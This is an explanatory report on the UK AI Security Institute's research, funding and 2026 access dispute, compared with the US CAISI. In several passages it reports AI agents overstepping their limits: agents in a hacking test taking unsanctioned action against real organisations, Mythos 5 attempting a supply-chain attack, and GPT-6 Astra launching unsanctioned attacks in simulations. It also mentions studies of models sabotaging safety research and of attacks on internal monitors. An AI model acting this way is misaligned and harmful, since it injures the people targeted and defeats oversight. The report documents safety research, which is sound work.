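By then several of the people behind the plan had left. In June 2026 Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts announced a non-profit research organisation with Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They first called the new organisation Sequent and later Resolution. Clark (2026) reported the launch in *Import AI 461*, using the founders' phrase "alignment is not on track".

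In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gave family reasons for returning to California; he did not leave in protest. He called AISI his favourite job to date and said he would stay on as an adviser. He also invited readers to apply for his old post, so the essay is partly a recruitment notice and his praise should be given somewhat less weight.

Irving had joined AISI believing that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, a view he now called "a bad take". He argued that companies tend to pursue a narrow range of strategies and that independent groups can try the rest. AISI also works on AI control, the practice of restricting and monitoring systems that may not be aligned. Irving said that no developer had such defences when AISI began this work, so its staff had to simulate them before attacking them. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic had since started using monitors.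 He did not claim that AISI had caused this change, but it suggests that the institute picked the subject early.

On 80,000 Hours he said that another reason to do such work in government is that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. Officials abroad paid more attention to independent testers' findings when AISI presented those findings alongside its own. He also said that AISI found it much easier to hire talented junior staff than senior researchers, which made it harder to replace the people who left in 2026. In October, UK AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* included a vacancy for an alignment workstream lead and an appeal for research directors.

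Irving was less confident about the alignment plan. He wrote that no single approach to alignment was very likely to succeed, so his next organisation would pursue several. Debate and asymptotic guarantees remain among them. Resolution's founders hope to prove such guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks, and then bring real training closer to those assumptions. Irving's position in 2026 was fairly close to that of the sceptic on the forum, who had said a year earlier that debate would probably fail but that the work around it would be worth having.

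The founders also changed their minds about who should do the work. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the team at AISI had made "a bet on field building", and that the new organisation was shifting towards having AI systems do much of the research. He expected superintelligence within two or three years. On that timetable, an economist who needs a year to learn the problem and another to solve it may finish too late. Irving allowed that progress might be slower, in which case AISI's original plan looks much better.

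Private funding now exceeds what AISI was able to raise. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a single grant more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's fund. Coefficient Giving was formerly called Open Philanthropy, and in 2025 its entire spending on technical alignment had looked small compared with that fund.

### February's predictions against AISI's later work

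The fear that AISI would stop studying AI systems that escape control turned out to be wrong. Alignment, control and autonomy were all still on AISI's list of research areas in June 2026, and the posts in *Updates on AISI's work* show that it was doing research on them. Its staff tested several Claude models for misalignment in 2025. In April 2026 they reported on whether models would sabotage safety research, and in July they described attacks on the monitors that AI companies use internally.

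AISI also encountered the problem directly in 2026, when AI agents in a routine test of hacking ability took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It disclosed the incident and in October published an analysis of why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). No criminal or hostile state had told the model to do this. AISI was therefore studying a harm without "a clear perpetrator", although the Center for AI Policy had predicted that the renamed institute would study only harms that had one.

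The AI Security Institute (AISI) did slightly more in its agenda to address the group's worry about ordinary malfunction. It listed dangers to health and security from "unreliable outputs" and dangers to infrastructure from AI built into core systems, each in a single line of the plans for Societal Resilience. AISI's blog has much more about agents that break rules than about systems that make mistakes.

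AISI also continued to study AI's social effects. It published a large study in *Science* in December 2025 on how chatbots persuade people, and another on whether they inform or mislead voters. In April 2026 its researchers found that the way users phrase their messages affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. For Societal Resilience, AISI analysed 177,000 tools used by AI agents to see what tasks the agents perform. It also ran a pilot study of productivity at work with the government's Future of Work Unit. The pilot touches on jobs, one of Michael Birtwistle's concerns. Two of his others, inequality and the environment, are not separate topics in the agenda or in the blog's titles.

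Heidy Khlaaf's concern about independence became more pressing after February 2025, as AISI signed or extended partnerships with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported its alignment fund. There is some evidence that this did not stop AISI from publishing results unwelcome to a donor. Seven months after announcing OpenAI's £5.6 million, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. However, outsiders cannot know what AISI chose not to publish. Khlaaf had also expected the institute to turn towards military uses of AI, but no post on the blog announces such work.

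The critics were right about bias. None of the titles or summaries on AISI's blog between the renaming and late October 2026 mentions bias, discrimination or fairness. This is not conclusive, because a paper on another subject may contain a relevant test. In 2024, AISI described the study of career advice for teenagers inside a general account of its methods, so a check of titles would have missed it. But AISI has announced no project on bias since the government said the institute would not focus on the subject.

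The agenda still covered career advice. The Human Influence team planned to study whether people who ask AI models about their health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. Unlike the 2024 study of teenagers, a study of the average user's wellbeing could miss that the advice steers some people towards lesser jobs because of their parents' income, even if it found that the advice helps people on average.

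## June 2025 to December 2026: comparisons with the US centre

### Lutnick's announcement

The United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute less than four months after Britain. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government agency for measurement and technical standards. Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name, as Peter Kyle had, but did not replace it with "security".

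Howard Lutnick complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He gave no example. The institute he was renaming had no power to censor or regulate anyone, so he was probably thinking of the previous administration's AI policy in general. Kyle had said only that free speech was not a matter for AISI's scientists, whereas Lutnick suggested that the US government had been violating it.

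CAISI was to be the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government. The department told it to help companies write voluntary standards and, if they agreed, test their models for national security risks. The tests would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI would also compare American AI with that of rival countries, look for backdoors in foreign systems, and coordinate testing with the defence and intelligence agencies. It would resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and work for US dominance of international AI standards.

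Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president had played down the British renaming, welcomed the American one as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025) disagreed in an opinion article that July, arguing that the US had moved from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". The announcement partly supports both views, because voluntary testing continued but the body, founded to study AI safety, now also had to help American companies compete.

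### Whether both governments turned away from safety

Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, treated the two renamings as a single change of direction. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, published on the international law blog Opinio Juris in November 2025, she credited Britain with much of the early international work on AI safety. She argued that Britain had abandoned this course in 2025 and aligned itself with new American priorities, and that both institutes "now focus only on security risks".

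Much of her evidence concerned language. NIST had told scientists working with CAISI to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and AISI had edited its website. The two governments had also proposed renaming the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, without success. She quoted the director of South Korea's institute as saying, "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

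The bodies' tasks look less alike than their vocabulary:

| Subject | AISI, from its May 2025 agenda | CAISI, from the June 2025 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud and other crime | Yes | Not listed |
| Loss of control and alignment | Yes | Not listed |
| AI's influence on people | Yes | Only foreign influence through adversaries' systems |
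| Bias and discrimination | No | Not listed |
| International competition in AI | Not listed | Yes |
| Opposing foreign regulation | Not listed | Yes |

Rachovitsa used "AI security" in the narrow sense the British government gave it in 2023, which does not cover either institute's work on chemical weapons. If "security" means protecting a country from its enemies, the word describes CAISI quite well, but it leaves out a large part of AISI's work.

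She also wrote that AISI's agenda seemed to leave "little leeway" for research on societal resilience and human influence. Both are among the agenda's six domains, and AISI published its large study of persuasion by chatbots the month after her article. AISI also kept working on harms that involve no attacker, such as the unsanctioned actions of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported such actions in nine of 43 test runs. On 29 November AISI's directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety methods had "significant limitations". They saw no reliable proof that these would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

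Her argument is stronger on bias, which neither government asked its institute to study. She objected to the American phrase "demonstrable risks" because it implies that social and psychological harms are hypothetical, despite documented cases. She argued that a harm will stay speculative if nobody investigates it. The phrase is an odd reason for leaving bias out, because researchers can demonstrate bias in a hiring tool by changing the name on a CV, but can only estimate the chance that AI will help someone carry out a biological attack.

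AISI and CAISI worked together after both were renamed. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that they jointly examined the two companies' systems, and that both companies made concrete security improvements as a result. This was security work in the ordinary sense, which both institutes' remits cover. It supports Rachovitsa's view that the governments had common priorities, but not her claim that the institutes did nothing else.

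Rachovitsa's own article contains evidence that Britain and the United States were diverging. The United States stayed out of the international network's second and third joint testing exercises, while Britain helped to lead both. Britain had also changed its institute's name first. Rachovitsa was right that both governments had dropped fairness from their institutes' work, but what she wrote about loss of control and alignment fits only the American announcement.

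### Budget and staff

AISI put its own funding at £66 million a year, about $88 million at mid-2025 exchange rates. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, put CAISI's much smaller operating budget at about $15 million in 2026. Congress had given CAISI up to $10 million for the financial year, and a government technology fund had lent it another $10 million to spread over two years.

IFP estimated that CAISI needed at least $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration had asked of it. It took the tasks in Lutnick's announcement and in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, sorted them into four groups and worked out the staff each would need. It assumed that each employee would cost about $350,000 a year, starting from a senior civil service salary of $195,200 and multiplying by 1.8 to cover other employment costs. The four groups came to $52 million:

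- $24.6 million to develop tests and standards
- $13.7 million to run the tests and follow AI progress at home and abroad
- $10.2 million to share findings, work with industry and shape international standards
- $3.5 million to bring AI experts into government

IFP then added managers and support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing power, which brought the total to as much as $84 million. It checked its staffing estimates against similar bodies, including AISI, which may be one reason the total was so close to AISI's budget.

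IFP's largest figure, $850 million, is what the United States would spend if its AI testing centre received the same share of government spending as Britain's does, not an amount IFP is requesting. But AISI's budget is £66 million, out of British public spending of roughly £1.3 trillion a year. The same share of US federal spending, which is roughly $7 trillion, would be about $350 million. IFP presumably used a larger budget for AISI or a narrower measure of British spending.

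Even $350 million would be more than twenty times CAISI's funding. But a share of national spending is a poor guide to what a testing centre needs, because both countries are testing the same few models and a test does not cost more in a larger country. The $84 million estimate is more useful because it is based on the work the centre would do.

The White House asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI in the 2027 financial year. That is close to IFP's estimate of $26 million for a minimal centre, which could run basic tests but would have little capacity to work with companies or other countries. IFP noted that officials had prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, two models much more capable of carrying out cyberattacks. The US agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

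The Federation of American Scientists published a more ambitious plan, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which put CAISI's budget in mid-2025 at $10 million, about a tenth of its British counterpart's. The plan proposed a "CAISI+" with 80 to 150 technical staff, costing $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Some tests require a copy of the model, which foreign spies might try to steal, so the centre would need a computing facility that was cut off from outside networks and could withstand attacks by other states. The facility could be fairly small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips.

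CAISI+ would study alignment and control, and test models for deception and power-seeking. These subjects were missing from Lutnick's list, but AISI already worked on them. FAS also wanted the centre's director to be able to warn the president directly about an emergency. Its plan would give CAISI a remit much closer to AISI's, and a formal crisis role that AISI does not have.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff. At IFP's cost per employee, CAISI's $15 million would pay for about 40 people, with nothing left for computing. FAS nevertheless credited CAISI with "rigorous model evaluations" that had earned the trust of industry. Besides testing models, AISI funds outside research and maintains Inspect, a free software framework for running AI tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States.

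### Voluntary testing and government pressure

Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. Kyle's plan to make Britain's testing agreements compulsory had still not become law. CAISI also depends on voluntary agreements, and FAS suggested only that the White House study whether CAISI needed stronger powers. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would give CAISI a basis in law and change its name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

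CAISI's weakness matters less because the government behind it has other ways to influence American companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August the administration finished an officially voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release, but it had not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Companies therefore had good reason to listen to American requests even when no law required them to, whereas AISI had no comparable source of pressure.

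### The access dispute of September and October 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in early September 2026 without first submitting it to AISI, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) noted that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic said that only some US organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

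On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) called this AISI's second blow of the month.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also gave another reason, "Because they're American companies". Stan (2026) wrote in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official had confirmed the report to Bloomberg and that Anthropic appeared to have complied. OpenAI declined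 to comment.

It is unclear whether the White House also prompted the decision on Mythos 5.1. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) wrote that the White House's order had led Anthropic to restrict the model, but the press had reported the restriction two weeks before learning of any request. The official told Politico that the US had applied the same policy to "every new frontier model", so the White House may well have asked earlier, in private.

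On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind. Butcher, citing The Telegraph, credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The next day the Cabinet Office confirmed in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was testing the latest models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, but AISI had gone without Mythos 5.1 for at least a month.

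In 2025, Shakeel Hashim described the new name as mainly an attempt to court Trump. If so, Britain gained little from it. Kommersant's Russian-language article *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that the White House restricted AISI's access anyway, and that Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

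The new name may still have had value in Washington. The official's stated reason was the companies' nationality, which had nothing to do with the institute's name. According to Stan, the US government had stopped Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so AISI was not the only outsider affected. Nobody can know whether an institute with "safety" in its name would have waited longer to regain access.

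A change of mood in Washington may have contributed as much to the reversal as Narayan did. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as a sign that the Trump administration was softening towards international AI safety work. Two days earlier, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. But the two governments still disagreed about regulation. Burnham had promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek common international safety standards, while Trump argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

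The new name could at most have won Britain a friendlier hearing, and a minister still had to lobby for access that AISI had previously received routinely. AISI had long depended on the companies' consent, and it now needed the US government's consent as well.

### What critics and supporters wanted next

Members of Parliament responded to this weakness by calling for legislation. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* called AISI's work "invaluable" but listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of a legal power to obtain models. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

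The government's October measures had not closed these gaps. They also asked AISI to work with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents. Ministers promised to consider new rules on reporting incidents but announced no power for AISI to demand a model.

Such a power would help if a company refused to cooperate, but it would have been less useful in September, when the obstacle was a foreign government. The committee acknowledged that firms in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, make most of the leading models. Parliament could require testing before a company sells a model in Britain. But if the US government then told the company not to submit the model, British customers might have to go without it.

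The House, a magazine about Parliament, also asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose. Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that AISI keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful AI agents, but is "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. AISI needs companies and foreign governments to see it as a helpful partner, and stronger legal powers could make that harder.

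Others saw AISI mainly as an example to follow. The New York Times profiled it in 2026 as a model for other governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in Tech Policy Press that ten other countries had set up similar bodies, often with British help. They called AISI "highly effective" and credited it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but they thought it could no longer count on privileged access and should rely on it less.

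Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggested that AISI should help build a British industry of companies that check AI systems. It could develop Inspect into a common standard and help the government decide what to require of firms that test AI for critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service would then certify the firms. They accepted that this would take AISI beyond security research, so ministers would have to widen its remit deliberately.

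They also wanted AISI to do more research on verification (ways to check claims about how an AI system was built and tested) and on tracing the actions of AI agents. They thought AISI could act as an "honest broker" between the two AI superpowers because it belongs to neither. Much of this work would not require early access to an American company's newest model, so AISI could have continued it throughout the dispute.

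Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned against spreading AISI's technical staff too thinly. They advised it not to become a research funder or to lead the use of AI in public services. AISI already funded research through the Alignment Project, which had brought in donors' money and specialists whom AISI could not have hired itself. But selecting projects takes up the time of senior researchers, whom AISI struggled to recruit, and the advice would leave research funding to other bodies.
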